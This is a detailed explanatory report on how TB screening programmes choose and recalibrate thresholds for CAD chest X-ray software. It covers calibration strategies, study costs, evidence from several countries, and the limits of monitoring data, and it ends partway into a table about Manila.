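*Beyond overall accuracy* recommends treating a software update as a change to a clinical intervention. The programme would run the new version alongside its current one until it had tested it, without letting the new scores affect anyone's care. It would then set a new threshold and keep a way to return to the old version. Codlin and colleagues doubt that many programmes will run two versions at once.

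A cheaper option is to keep a collection of X-rays with laboratory results and run each new version on it. Fehr and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would be enough or whether each update needs a new pilot study. If the patients and machines haven't changed, the stored images should be enough to find a new threshold. But the collection has to include laboratory results for people who scored low on the old version, because the new version may rank some of them much higher.

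## How does a programme set its own threshold, and what does that cost?

In its 2021 guideline, WHO calls it "essential" to calibrate the threshold for each product in each setting and population. WHO also advises programmes to keep comparing the results with human readings and laboratory tests afterwards. The Stop TB Partnership, an organisation hosted by the United Nations, teaches four ways of choosing a threshold. A programme can keep its first threshold, adjust it when results look wrong, recalibrate it in repeated rounds, or run a full calibration study. Each takes more data and statistical skill than the one before.

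All four work better if the programme first decides what it wants the threshold to achieve. The last few cases are usually the most expensive to find. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a practical guide from 2021, gives an example from screening centres in Bangladesh. At 85% sensitivity, CAD4TB version 7 saved 70% of the Xpert tests needed to test everyone. At 95% sensitivity, it saved 51%. A community campaign with a fixed budget might choose 85%, while an immigration service might insist on 95%.

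*Beyond overall accuracy* describes the same choice in a large Philippine project. Raising the qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but also the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These figures are rough because most people below the threshold never had a laboratory test.

### Keeping the first threshold or adjusting it by eye

Stop TB Partnership calls the simplest strategy "set and forget". The programme takes a threshold from its own experience, a published study or the software company, and keeps it until the project ends, without collecting local data. This relies on the software performing as well on the new population as on the one the threshold came from, which the training material describes as unlikely. The differences between countries described earlier support that judgement. The guide describes the strategy as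 an acceptable compromise for programmes that lack the resources for a better one.

Reactive adjustment starts the same way, but the programme also records each person's details, X-ray, score and laboratory result. Some people who score below the threshold still get a sputum test or a radiologist's reading because they have other signs of TB. If many of them turn out to have the disease, the programme lowers the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1, or 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. If too few of the laboratory tests are positive, it raises the threshold.

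This takes little statistical skill, but it assumes that the errors staff see are a fair sample of all errors. The low scorers who get a test mostly have symptoms, so staff may never see the missed cases among people who feel well. A low share of positive tests can also mislead. If a team moved to a district with less TB, this share would fall even if the software worked just as well there. The team might then raise its threshold and miss more cases.

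Another weakness is that a change of five or ten points usually matters more on CAD4TB version 6, whose scores are close together, than on version 7. A programme could avoid this problem by first checking how many of its past X-rays scored between the old and new thresholds.

### Recalibrating in repeated rounds

Researchers at Google and the Stop TB Partnership designed a more systematic method, iterative threshold score calibration. The programme screens people while it refines the threshold. An annex to the Stop TB Partnership guide sets out the procedure, which amounts to this:

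1. Choose a target: a certain sensitivity, a certain share of positive laboratory tests, or a certain share of people sent for a test. Choose a starting threshold and a maximum number of rounds. Divide the sample size of a full calibration study by that number to get the sample for each round.
2. X-ray a new sample of people and score the images. If the target is sensitivity, give everyone in the sample a laboratory test. For the other two targets, test only people at or above the current threshold.
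3. Add the results to those from all earlier rounds and calculate how close the current threshold comes to the target. Stop if a statistical test shows that it has reached the target, or if there are no rounds left.
4. Otherwise, find the threshold that would have met the target in the combined data. Use it for the next round and return to step 2.

The method assumes that the people in each round resemble those the programme will screen later. It also assumes that the population, machines and software stay the same throughout, because it pools old and new results.

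A programme that aims for a certain sensitivity needs laboratory results from people with low scores too. If it tests only people above the threshold, the software will have flagged every known case, and measured sensitivity will always be 100%. A programme with a sensitivity target that uses all its rounds will therefore test as many people as a full study would. The method's advantages are that screening can begin at once and that the programme may be able to stop early.

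Stopping early is risky when there are few cases. Suppose a full study needs 27,600 people, 138 of them with TB, and the programme divides this into six rounds. The first round will include about 23 people with TB. If the software finds 90% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and the next threshold will depend on the two or three cases with the lowest scores. The guide says that early rounds can be noisy and that the method needs further work to reduce the swings. It leaves the details of the statistical test for a later publication.

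The other two targets require fewer laboratory tests, but they don't measure how many cases are missed. If a team tests only people who score 40 or more, it can work out what share of tests would have been positive at a threshold of 50. It can't do this for a threshold of 30, because nobody who scored between 30 and 39 had a test. To set the share of people sent for a test, the team needs no laboratory results, because it can rank the scores and count down from the top. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Manila that chose its first threshold in roughly this way.

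### Running a full calibration study

The most rigorous strategy is to follow WHO's 2021 toolkit. The toolkit is for programmes that have already decided to use CAD, so following it doesn't involve comparing the software with human readers. It includes a study protocol template and an online tool for analysing the results.

The programme first defines where and for whom it will use the software. Several sites can share one study if they serve the same kind of population, but a city hospital, a clinic for miners and a rural screening campaign may each need a separate study. After an ethics committee approves the plan, staff invite every eligible person aged 15 or over, one after another, until they have enough participants. Every participant has an X-ray and gives one or two sputum samples, whatever the X-ray shows. The software's scores don't affect anyone's care during the study.

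Staff then upload each person's score and TB result to the online tool, and can add age group, past TB, HIV, diabetes and smoking. They also enter the size of the population they plan to screen, the prevalence of TB and the price of a laboratory test. For every possible threshold, the tool calculates sensitivity and specificity, then estimates the number of missed cases, the total spending on tests and the cost per case found. The programme still has to weigh these outcomes and choose a threshold.

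This strategy assumes that the participants represent the people the programme will screen later, which may not be true if many of those invited refuse or can't produce sputum. It also assumes that the laboratory test correctly shows who has TB. WHO recommends a rapid molecular test such as Xpert as the reference, so a study without culture may produce a threshold that is slightly too high for finding the faintest disease.

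### Why the study needs so many people

The number of participants depends mainly on how many people with TB the study must include. WHO's figures match the usual formula for estimating a percentage:

number of cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin of error²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 138 cases. If the true sensitivity is 90%, about 95% of studies of this size will give an estimate between 85% and 95%. A sensitivity of 70% would need 323 cases for the same margin, because percentages closer to 50% vary more from sample to sample. A programme that plans for 90% and finds 70% will therefore have a margin of about 7.6 points instead of 5.

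To find 138 cases, a study must screen 27,600 people where there are 500 TB cases per 100,000, but 69,000 where there are only 200 per 100,000. The table assumes one Xpert test per person and uses two of WHO's other planning figures, a price of $13 per test and a site capacity of ten tests a day for 20 days a month.

| People with TB | People to screen for 138 cases | Cost of Xpert tests | Time with one site |
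|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 69,000 | $897,000 | 29 years |
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 | 11.5 years |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 | Almost 3 years |
| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 | 7 months |
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 | 3.5 months |

The programme must also pay for a study manager, ethical review (about $1,000) and sometimes sample transport. Adding sites would shorten the study but not reduce the number of tests. The study is affordable in a busy clinic where a fifth of patients have TB, but most programmes could not afford it in a community where 0.5% of people do. The toolkit warns that this design may be too expensive where TB prevalence is below 1%.

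Setting separate thresholds for different groups requires even more people. To measure 90% sensitivity with the same precision in people with HIV, a study needs 138 TB cases in that group. If a quarter of the people with TB have HIV and overall TB prevalence is 0.5%, the study would have to screen about 110,000 people. Few programmes could do that just to set a threshold, so most will have to rely on pooled data from several places or accept much less certain figures for each group.

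### The cheaper design and its bias

A case-control study avoids most of this screening by choosing people whose TB status is already known. It needs only 276 people, 138 with TB and 138 without. If the programme already has X-rays and laboratory results for the people with TB, it may have to test only the other 138, which would cost about $1,800 at WHO's price. But 138 people without TB are enough to measure specificity to within five points only if specificity is around 90%. At 70%, the margin is again about 7.6 points.

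The more serious risk is spectrum bias, caused by the spectrum effect described earlier. Clinic records are the easiest source of confirmed cases but a poor guide to community screening. If a South African community programme calibrated CAD4TB version 7 on clinic cases, it could choose a threshold of 36, expecting to miss a tenth of its cases, and miss more than a quarter.

A different error occurs if the participants without TB are mostly healthy people with clear lungs. Specificity will look too high, and the programme will run out of tests when it starts screening people with old scars. WHO says the study should take existing data only from people who resemble the target population, and suggests recent prevalence surveys as a source for community screening. If someone has several X-rays on file, researchers should use the earliest, from the time of diagnosis. A case-control study also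 can't measure how common TB is, so the programme has to supply that figure before the online tool can estimate the number of tests per case.

Some buyers can get a small version of this study from the software company. Stop TB Partnership says programmes buying through its purchasing service, the Global Drug Facility, receive a calibration with the package. For CAD4TB, Delft Imaging analyses at most 200 of the programme's X-rays, 100 from people with TB and 100 "normal" ones, and advises on a threshold. The company does this only once, so the programme needs another method if the population changes.

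The sample is less inadequate than it looks, because with 100 cases the margin of error around 90% sensitivity is about 6 points, only one point wider than with 138. The source of the images matters more. If the 100 cases are clinic patients and the 100 "normal" images show perfectly clear lungs, the result will be precise but wrong for community screening. These terms may soon change, because the Global Drug Facility is choosing its CAD suppliers again. According to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026), companies have until 31 December 2026 to apply.

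### Reusing a national survey in Lesotho

Many countries with a lot of TB have already X-rayed thousands of people to estimate how common the disease is. Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues used one such survey, from Lesotho in 2019, to choose a threshold for a clinical trial (*Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, 2024). They ran CAD4TB version 7 on the stored X-rays of 17,070 people. One of the researchers receives royalties from Delft Imaging, which makes CAD4TB.

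The difficulty was that the survey team had asked for sputum only from people with symptoms or an X-ray that looked abnormal to a clinician in the field. Of the 5,893 people who met either condition, 5,214 had a clear result, and 142 of them had TB. The other 679 had no clear result, for example because they couldn't produce sputum or the culture was contaminated. The remaining 11,177 people had no symptoms and a normal-looking X-ray, so the team had not asked them for sputum.

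The team tried six ways of handling the people without results. Two used multiple imputation, which predicts the missing results many times from details such as age, symptoms and X-ray score, and combines the answers. Another used latent class analysis, which assumes that any test can be wrong and estimates each person's chance of having TB from all the tests together. The table shows what each approach implies at a threshold of 13.

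| People who didn't qualify for a test | People who qualified but had no result | Estimated prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 2.7% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Assumed free of TB | Assumed free of TB | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Assumed free of TB | Left out | 0.87% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Assumed free of TB | Imputed | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Imputed | Imputed | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
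| Latent class analysis | Latent class analysis | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

The first row shows how much specificity falls when a study leaves out everyone without a result. A programme that planned from those figures would expect about 4,460 false alarms for every 10,000 people without TB, compared with about 2,500 to 2,600 under the other approaches.

Vanobberghen and colleagues recommend the simplest solution, assuming that everyone without a result is free of TB. Any threshold from 9 to 13 then finds 128 of the 142 known cases, so they chose 13, which needs the fewest tests. They call the assumption robust because imputing results only for people who should have had a test barely changed the figures. They trust the last two rows less because both methods assume that people who didn't qualify for a test resemble tested people with similar recorded characteristics, which probably assigns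 TB to some healthy people.

Their argument is reasonable, but a few undetected cases could change the sensitivity estimate substantially. If only ten of the 11,177 people who didn't qualify (fewer than one in a thousand) had TB and scored below 13, sensitivity would be 84% instead of 90%. Survey staff tested 128 of these people by mistake and found no TB, but so few tests can't rule out a rate that low. Vanobberghen and colleagues estimate that about five cases went undetected in this group, which would lower sensitivity by at most four points. This assumes that the clinicians reading the X-rays missed no larger a share of cases in people without symptoms than in people with them. If disease is harder to see on an X-ray in people who feel well, the true number could be higher.

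Even among the known cases, sensitivity at a threshold of 13 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 94%. Lowering the threshold to 4 would find five more of the 142 cases, but would flag about 4,500 more people without TB, or 900 for each extra case. A programme that insisted on being sure of 90% sensitivity would flag many more people without TB for a small and uncertain gain. A threshold of 13 is therefore a good starting point for community screening in Lesotho, as long as the programme treats 90% sensitivity as an optimistic estimate.

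The study also found that at some thresholds sensitivity was about 30 points lower in women than in men. Only 49 women had TB, so the size of the gap is unclear, but it is worth checking for elsewhere. The standard list of variables in WHO's toolkit doesn't include sex, so a programme that follows it exactly could miss such a difference.

Reusing the survey saved a lot of work, because at Lesotho's prevalence a new study by WHO's main design would need sputum from about 15,000 people. Researchers can also rescore the stored X-rays after each software update. But a survey can't help set a threshold for clinics, and it becomes less useful as the population and X-ray machines change. Vanobberghen and colleagues recommend their approach only where the population, and the share of people who should have had a test but didn't, are similar to Lesotho's.

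### What programmes do in practice

Many programmes never calibrate. Vanobberghen and colleagues say that money and logistics often prevent it. Carnimeo and colleagues add that WHO's toolkit may be impractical for some programmes and that the Stop TB Partnership guide lacks step-by-step instructions. Programmes often rely on experience instead. In a case study in the Stop TB Partnership guide, a Zambian team says it usually chooses a threshold based on its earlier projects and the data it collected in them. The team skipped a local check of CAD4TB because it already knew the product. This may work when the patients are similar and the software version is the same, but the team was now screening children, for whom it had not yet defined a threshold.

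Some programmes with access to a radiologist run the software alongside the radiologist for a few weeks and send anyone flagged by either for a test. If the people flagged only by the radiologist turn out not to have TB, the software's threshold is probably low enough to match the radiologist. This costs much less than a full study, but it can't reveal cases that both miss. Programmes also raise the threshold when the laboratory has a backlog and lower it when there are tests to spare. Users value this flexibility because it is harder to get a radiologist to be slightly less cautious for a short time. In Manila, the adjustable threshold also made staff more confident in the software.

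These changes require someone to alter the threshold setting, which only the manufacturer can do, according to the Stop TB Partnership module. The module's course opens with USAID's *WHO Policy Update on TB Screening for Early Case Finding* (2022), so that statement is now about four years old, and it no longer seems safe to treat as a general rule. RCRT (2026), an evaluation document from the Thai radiologists' college, describes the threshold in CAD4TB version 7 as user-defined. Delft Imaging's user manual includes a settings page showing the threshold selected for each project.

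Neither document makes clear whether a local manager can change the threshold without the company's help, and this may differ between products and contracts. A buyer should ask who can change the threshold, how long it takes and whether the software records each change. The Stop TB Partnership guide lists the threshold in use among the figures a programme should monitor. Unless the programme records the threshold's value and the date it was set, a later rise or fall in the number of cases found would be very hard to interpret.

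## How much does adjusting thresholds gain?

A new threshold is worthwhile if it finds more people with TB for the same number of tests, or as many people with fewer tests. Researchers have measured this gain in some detail for groups of people within one programme but hardly at all for different sites, although WHO's advice to calibrate locally is mainly about sites.

### Thresholds by age and sex in Uganda

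The most detailed evidence comes from Sung and colleagues. Between June 2022 and March 2024, their teams put up tents around Kampala, near health facilities and in busy places such as markets and transport hubs. They X-rayed 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms, and scored the images with qXR version 3.2. At first the teams asked for sputum only from people who scored at least 0.5, the threshold the maker recommends. They lowered the threshold to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, partly to use spare laboratory capacity. Of the 7,219 people with a valid Xpert Ultra result, 382 tested positive.

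The chance that a given score meant TB varied by sex and age. The teams found TB in 1.2% of the men they screened and 0.3% of the women. TB was about equally common above and below the age of 40, but 26% of the older people scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of the younger ones. A mid-range score was therefore much less likely to mean TB in an older woman than in a young man.

For each of four groups, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the chance of a positive test rises with the score. They then read off the scores at which that chance reached 2% and 1%.

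| Group | Threshold at a 2% chance | Threshold at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |

For a fair comparison, the researchers compared the four thresholds with the single threshold that gave the same specificity. For the 2% rule, that threshold was 0.65. Specificity was 96.1% either way, and sensitivity was 76.9% with four thresholds and 75.0% with one (p = 0.046). For the 1% rule, specificity was 91.0% either way, and sensitivity was 85.1% with four thresholds and 83.5% with one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). All these sensitivities assume that 0.1% of the people who scored below 0.1, who weren't tested, would have tested positive.

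A gain of 1.9 percentage points means detecting about six more people out of a little over 300 with TB. The gain is no longer statistically significant if trace results, the faintest kind of positive on Xpert Ultra, count as negative, or if the analysis includes people from the first five months. Dividing people by sex alone gained 0.9 points and dividing them by age alone lost 0.6, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose and tested their thresholds on the same people, which tends to favour whichever method has more thresholds to fit. Still, the benefit of using age and sex together is probably small but real, because it was between one and two points in almost every version of the analysis.

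The gain is small because few people with TB have scores in the range where the choice of threshold matters. Of the 382 people with a positive test, 272 scored 0.9 or more, and all four thresholds would have flagged them. The thresholds are uncertain for the same reason. Only 30 women with positive results scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so the threshold of 0.89 for older women depends on very few cases. Sung and colleagues warn that the thresholds may be sensitive to changes in how the software performs, and a programme with four thresholds would have to check all of them after an update.

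### One lower threshold in the same data

Moving the single threshold had a much larger effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised sensitivity from 79.1% to 89.9% and cut specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%. The drop in specificity means about 1,120 more tests for every 10,000 people without TB.

These extra tests were far less likely to find a case. Among people who scored 0.5 or more, the laboratory needed about eight tests to find one case. Among those who scored between 0.1 and 0.5, it needed about 83, and for scores between 0.1 and 0.2 it needed 127. A programme willing to run 50 tests per case would not lower its threshold to 0.1, while one willing to run 100 might lower it most of the way.

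Lowering the threshold uses more tests, while dividing people into groups does not, but the two results can still be put on the same scale. Lowering the single threshold from 0.65 to 0.5 raised sensitivity by 4.1 points and reduced specificity by 1.3 points. At that rate, a programme could match the benefit of the four thresholds by giving up about 0.6 points of specificity, or 60 more tests for every 10,000 people. Using the four thresholds avoids those extra tests, which is a useful saving for a laboratory at its limit, given that there are already 390 false alarms per 10,000 people. A laboratory with tests to spare would do better to lower the threshold for everyone.

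Sung and colleagues studied groups within one programme, using one product. They did not compare thresholds for different sites, so their small gain is not evidence that local calibration is pointless. Some differences between places described earlier are far larger than those between men and women in Uganda.

### Adding the patient's details to the score

Geric, Tavaziva and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the threshold*, address the question of sites a little more directly. They pooled data from four studies of TB triage, with 4,733 people, 805 of whom had TB. For each of two commercial products, they fitted a logistic regression that estimated a person's chance of having TB from the software's score and the person's age, sex, HIV status, past TB and study site. A programme would then apply its threshold for testing to this estimated chance instead of to the software's score.

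In its simplest form, such a formula adds the terms together:

log-odds of TB = constant + (weight × score) + site term + terms for age, sex, HIV and past TB

A person with a high total from the other terms needs a lower score to qualify for a test. The formula therefore works much like setting a separate threshold for each combination of site and patient group, but one set of data is enough to estimate them all.

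At 90% sensitivity, specificity rose from 71% to 75% for one product and from 69% to 75% for the other. In a clinic where 17% of patients have TB, as in the pooled data, this would avoid 33 to 50 tests per 1,000 patients, or roughly a tenth of the total. The gain looks more worthwhile than the one in Uganda, perhaps because the formula included HIV and past TB. About a fifth of the people had HIV, and about a fifth had had TB before.

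The comparison does not separate the site's contribution from that of the patients' details. The site term reflects how common TB is at that site, and anything about the X-ray machine or the patients that shifts the scores there. A fifth clinic would have no site term until it had collected its own laboratory results, so the formula still requires local data.

### Local thresholds against makers' defaults

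No published trial or controlled before-and-after study appears to have compared the number of cases found using a locally set threshold with the number found using the maker's default. The closest evidence comes from two programmes that changed their thresholds while they were running.

In Manila, Carnimeo and colleagues started CAD4TB version 7 at a threshold of 25. After two weeks the software was sending 37.5% of people for a test, more than the 35% the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the team raised it to 32. The share of screened people found to have TB fell from 4.9% at 28 to 4.2% at 32, a drop of one-seventh, but the higher threshold almost certainly did not cause all of it. At the lower threshold, only seven of 340 people with TB had scored between 28 and 31, so the change should have lowered the share by only about 0.1 percentage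 points. The rest of the drop must reflect chance or differences in who came for screening.

The team also worked out what results other thresholds would have given for the people it had screened at 28. This is much stronger evidence than the change over time because it compares thresholds on the same people. The last column shows how many extra tests are needed to find each additional case, compared with the row above.

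| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (maker's default) | 639 | 252 | – |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 6 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 17 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

The default of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. The team considered this unacceptable, and it is the best direct evidence that a default can be badly wrong for a programme. But the table also shows that the threshold did not have to be exact. A threshold of 40, borrowed from a similar city, would have found 92% of the same cases with little more than half the tests. Most of the benefit came from avoiding 60 rather than from the later adjustments.

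(The 340 cases leave out nearly everyone with TB who scored below 28, so the true share missed at each threshold is somewhat higher.)

In Nigeria, changes in who was screened far outweighed any effect of the threshold. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* (Eneogu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with two screening trucks. Its managers ruled out a full calibration study as too expensive and instead tried a CAD4TB threshold of 40 for eight days. The software flagged 41% of people, three times as many as the trucks' laboratories could test, and the project found two cases among 1,875 people. After raising the threshold to 60, the project found 196 cases among the next 11,280 people, and the number of tests per case fell from 385 to eight.

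The project found more cases because it screened different people, since a higher threshold cannot find more cases in the same people. During the eight-day trial, 62% of participants were women and the trucks visited no prisons. In the next phase, 58% were men and about one site in six was a prison. The project later lowered the threshold to 56 in the north, where the laboratory had spare tests, which found two more people with TB. Local thresholds kept the workload manageable, but two cases were far too few to show where the threshold should have been.

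### The thresholds that trials used

Trials of CAD-guided screening have compared it with usual care or with another way of screening, but not one threshold with another. Their researchers generally chose the thresholds themselves:

| Trial setting | Product | Threshold | How researchers chose it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients with a cough, Malawi | CAD4TB version 5 | 45 | Pilot studies and talks with the maker | 68% |
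| Hospital patients with HIV, Malawi | CAD4TB version 6 | 60 | Review of local X-rays with a radiologist | 51% |
| Communities, South Africa | CAD4TB version 7 | Set for the site | Earlier survey with a similar X-ray machine | 9% |
| Communities, Lesotho | CAD4TB version 7 | Set for the site | Earlier survey with a similar X-ray machine | 30% |

The Ugandan data also come from a trial, which is still under way. Its researchers, too, abandoned the default threshold, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1.

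The first trial in the table, *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 1,462 clinic patients to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus an X-ray read by the software. Within 56 days, 15 people in the X-ray group had started TB treatment, half of them within a day, compared with five under usual care. The trial suggests that CAD can speed up treatment, though the numbers are small. It gives no reason to think 45 was the right threshold, since the software spared only a third of patients a laboratory test.

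*Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults* (Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised admission days at a Malawian hospital. On some days, patients with HIV had an X-ray read by CAD and two urine tests for TB as well as usual care. Of these patients, 22.2% started TB treatment, compared with 11.5% under usual care alone, but deaths were about equal. The increase seems to have come mainly from one of the urine tests, so the trial provides little evidence about the software and even less about its threshold.

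The trial in South Africa and Lesotho is the most informative about setting thresholds by site. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, screened 20,023 adults at home to find out whether a blood test for inflammation could reduce the number of Xpert tests, and concluded that it could not. CAD alone found 69 of the 73 people with TB in the main analysis, while CAD followed by the blood test found 60 and cost 37% more per case.

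Early in the trial, the researchers had to reset their thresholds because the two sites' X-ray machines produced different scores. They aimed for about 90% sensitivity at each site, using data from earlier surveys. They matched surveys to sites by X-ray machine rather than by country, so data from Lesotho's national survey set the South African threshold, and data from a rural South African survey set the Lesotho threshold.

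Even a threshold set carefully for a site can give an unexpected workload there. The software flagged 9.3% of people in South Africa and 30.2% in Lesotho. Judging from the published costs, it found about 31 cases in South Africa and 41 in Lesotho, or roughly 21 people flagged per case in South Africa and 94 in Lesotho. Differences between the participants may explain part of the gap, since those in Lesotho were older (a median of 46 years, compared with 35) and far more of them had worked as miners. Reither and colleagues conclude that borrowed data are suitable only if the machines are identical or the scores have a similar distribution, and that the population matters too.

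The missing comparison could follow the design of the same trial, in which every participant went through both ways of screening, so the researchers needed no separate control group. A programme could compare two thresholds by X-raying everyone once, testing everyone above the lower threshold, and counting the cases that the higher one would have missed. The Manila team did this after the fact at one site. Doing it at several sites, with the local threshold fixed in advance, would show how much calibration improves on a default threshold and how much that improvement varies between sites.

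### The case for and against separate thresholds

WHO's advice to calibrate locally is well supported as a warning against copying a threshold. The makers' default thresholds would have missed at least a quarter of cases both in Manila and in the South African communities that Scott and colleagues studied. There is much less evidence that each site needs its own full study to set a precise threshold, and in Manila a rough one would have worked nearly as well.

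Separate thresholds for groups of people have a different justification. Sung and colleagues point out that doctors already consider age, sex, HIV and symptoms when they decide whom to test, while mass screening usually ignores most of this information. Age and sex take almost no effort to record, so even a small gain may be worth having.

But the 2% rule gives every group the same return on a test, not the same chance of being diagnosed. Under the single threshold of 0.65, an older Ugandan woman who scored 0.8 would have been tested. Under the stratified thresholds she would not, and the laboratory would instead test younger men with scores around 0.5. This finds more cases overall, but some older women with TB would no longer be diagnosed. Health officials might reasonably reject this trade-off, particularly where the software already has more difficulty detecting TB in women, as it may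 have had in Lesotho.

A low common threshold would be simpler and would protect against the worst errors. Vanobberghen and colleagues' threshold of 13 for CAD4TB version 7 would have found between 75% and 90% of cases in the South African communities, compared with 62% at a default of 50. But a lower threshold means more people need testing. In Manila, a threshold of 27 already used all the tests the laboratory could do, so a threshold of 13 would have exceeded the laboratory's capacity. A low threshold suits programmes that can test a third or more of the people they X-ray, but many programmes can't test that many.

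For some programmes, changing the product would help more than changing the threshold. Qin and colleagues compared 12 products, whose AUCs ranged from under 0.8 to about 0.9. In the Tanzanian clinics, qXR's specificity was 16 points higher than CAD4TB's, about three times the gain Geric and colleagues got from adding site and patient details to the score. A new product would still need a suitable threshold.

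Testing everyone would make the threshold unnecessary. Reither and colleagues estimated that giving all their participants an Xpert test would have cost $6,961 per case found, compared with $5,454 for screening with CAD first. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, and universal testing would also have found people whom the software missed. Universal testing makes most sense where a large share of patients have TB or where the software would flag most of them anyway, as in the Malawian clinic. In a community where one person in 200 has TB, it would take about 200 tests to find each case, so a cheaper laboratory test could affect the choice between testing everyone and screening first more than any adjustment to the threshold.

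## Can a programme see from its own data that the software is missing cases?

A programme that gives laboratory tests only to the people its software flags finds out about false alarms within days, but not about missed cases, because a person with TB who scores below the threshold goes home without a test. Statisticians call this selective testing partial verification. A software update, a new X-ray machine or a move to another district could therefore lower sensitivity without anyone noticing.

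### What the usual indicators can hide

The Stop TB Partnership guide proposes eight indicators for monitoring the software, including the number of people screened, the share flagged, the share of flagged people sent for a test and the share of tests that are positive. None of the eight counts people with TB who scored below the threshold. Most programmes also report their yield, the number of cases found per 1,000 people screened.

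If everyone flagged has a test, the yield is simply the share flagged multiplied by the share of tests that are positive. The programme therefore has two independent numbers, but they depend on three unknowns: prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Very different combinations of the three can produce the same indicators, as in this invented programme that screens 10,000 people:

| Situation | Share flagged | Tests positive | Cases found per 1,000 | Cases missed |
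|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 1% have TB, sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 9.0 | 10 of 100 |
| TB is more common (1.3%) but fainter (sensitivity 70%) | 10.8% | 8.4% | 9.1 | 39 of 130 |
| An update lowers all scores (sensitivity 70%, specificity 96%) | 4.7% | 15.0% | 7.0 | 30 of 100 |
| TB is fainter (sensitivity 70%) | 10.6% | 6.6% | 7.0 | 30 of 100 |
| TB is less common (0.78%) | 10.6% | 6.6% | 7.0 | 8 of 78 |

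In the second row, the programme misses almost four times as many people as at the start, but its indicators barely change. After the update in the third row, the share of positive tests nearly doubles, which a manager could easily take for an improvement. The last two rows have identical indicators, although the software has become worse in only one of them.

The third row resembles the update from CAD4TB version 6 to version 7 in rural South Africa, which would have tripled the number of missed cases if the threshold had stayed the same. Judging from Fehr and colleagues' figures, the share of positive tests would have risen from about 2% to more than 6%. The yield would have fallen from about nine cases per 1,000 people to seven, but a programme might have attributed this drop to screening in a district with less TB.

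### How many cases the Ugandan study could have missed

Once a programme knows how many cases it has found, its sensitivity depends on how common TB is among the people it did not flag:

sensitivity = cases found ÷ (cases found + unflagged people × share of them with TB)

In the Ugandan study by Sung and colleagues, 382 people who scored at least 0.1 tested positive, and 43,886 people scored below 0.1 and had no test. The formula gives these results:

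| Share of low scorers with TB | Cases missed | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 22 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 90% |
| 0.2% | 88 | 81% |
| 0.3% | 132 | 74% |

The study's own estimates, which leave out its first months, are almost the same. Sensitivity is 89.9% if 0.1% of low scorers have TB and 74.5% if 0.3% do. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.83, while specificity stays at about 84%. Two more TB cases in every 1,000 low scorers are therefore enough to make the software look mediocre instead of excellent.

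For their main results, Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of people with nearly normal X-rays had TB, based on another Ugandan study in which everyone had an Xpert Ultra test. Their upper limit was the estimated national prevalence, 0.3%. That may be realistic even for this group, because the teams chose neighbourhoods where they expected a lot of TB, and the cases they found already amounted to 0.7% of everyone screened. *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis from the same project, first assumed that nobody scoring below 0.1 had TB, then tried rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. At 0.5%, sensitivity in the full study would be only 64%.

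The results just above the threshold of 0.1 give little idea of how fast the rate of positive tests falls at lower scores. Xpert Ultra was positive in 0.8% of people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2 and in 0.9% of those who scored between 0.2 and 0.3, so the rate is almost flat in that range.

Testing 1,000 randomly chosen low scorers would not answer the question either. If 0.3% of all low scorers had TB, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no cases in the sample. Finding none would therefore nearly rule out rates above 0.3%, but it could not show whether the software finds 74% of cases or 95%.

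### The programme in Manila

Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical aid organisation, ran the Manila programme with the city's health department, using an X-ray truck in the crowded district of Tondo. Carnimeo and colleagues report that the team chose its first threshold without any laboratory results. In the months before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people for a test. The team scored the same 641 images with the software and found that the 224th highest score was 27.03, then set the threshold at 25 as a precaution. At that threshold the software referred about as many people as the radiologists had, but they could have been different people.

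| Threshold | People screened | Referred because of their score | Tests positive | Cases found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
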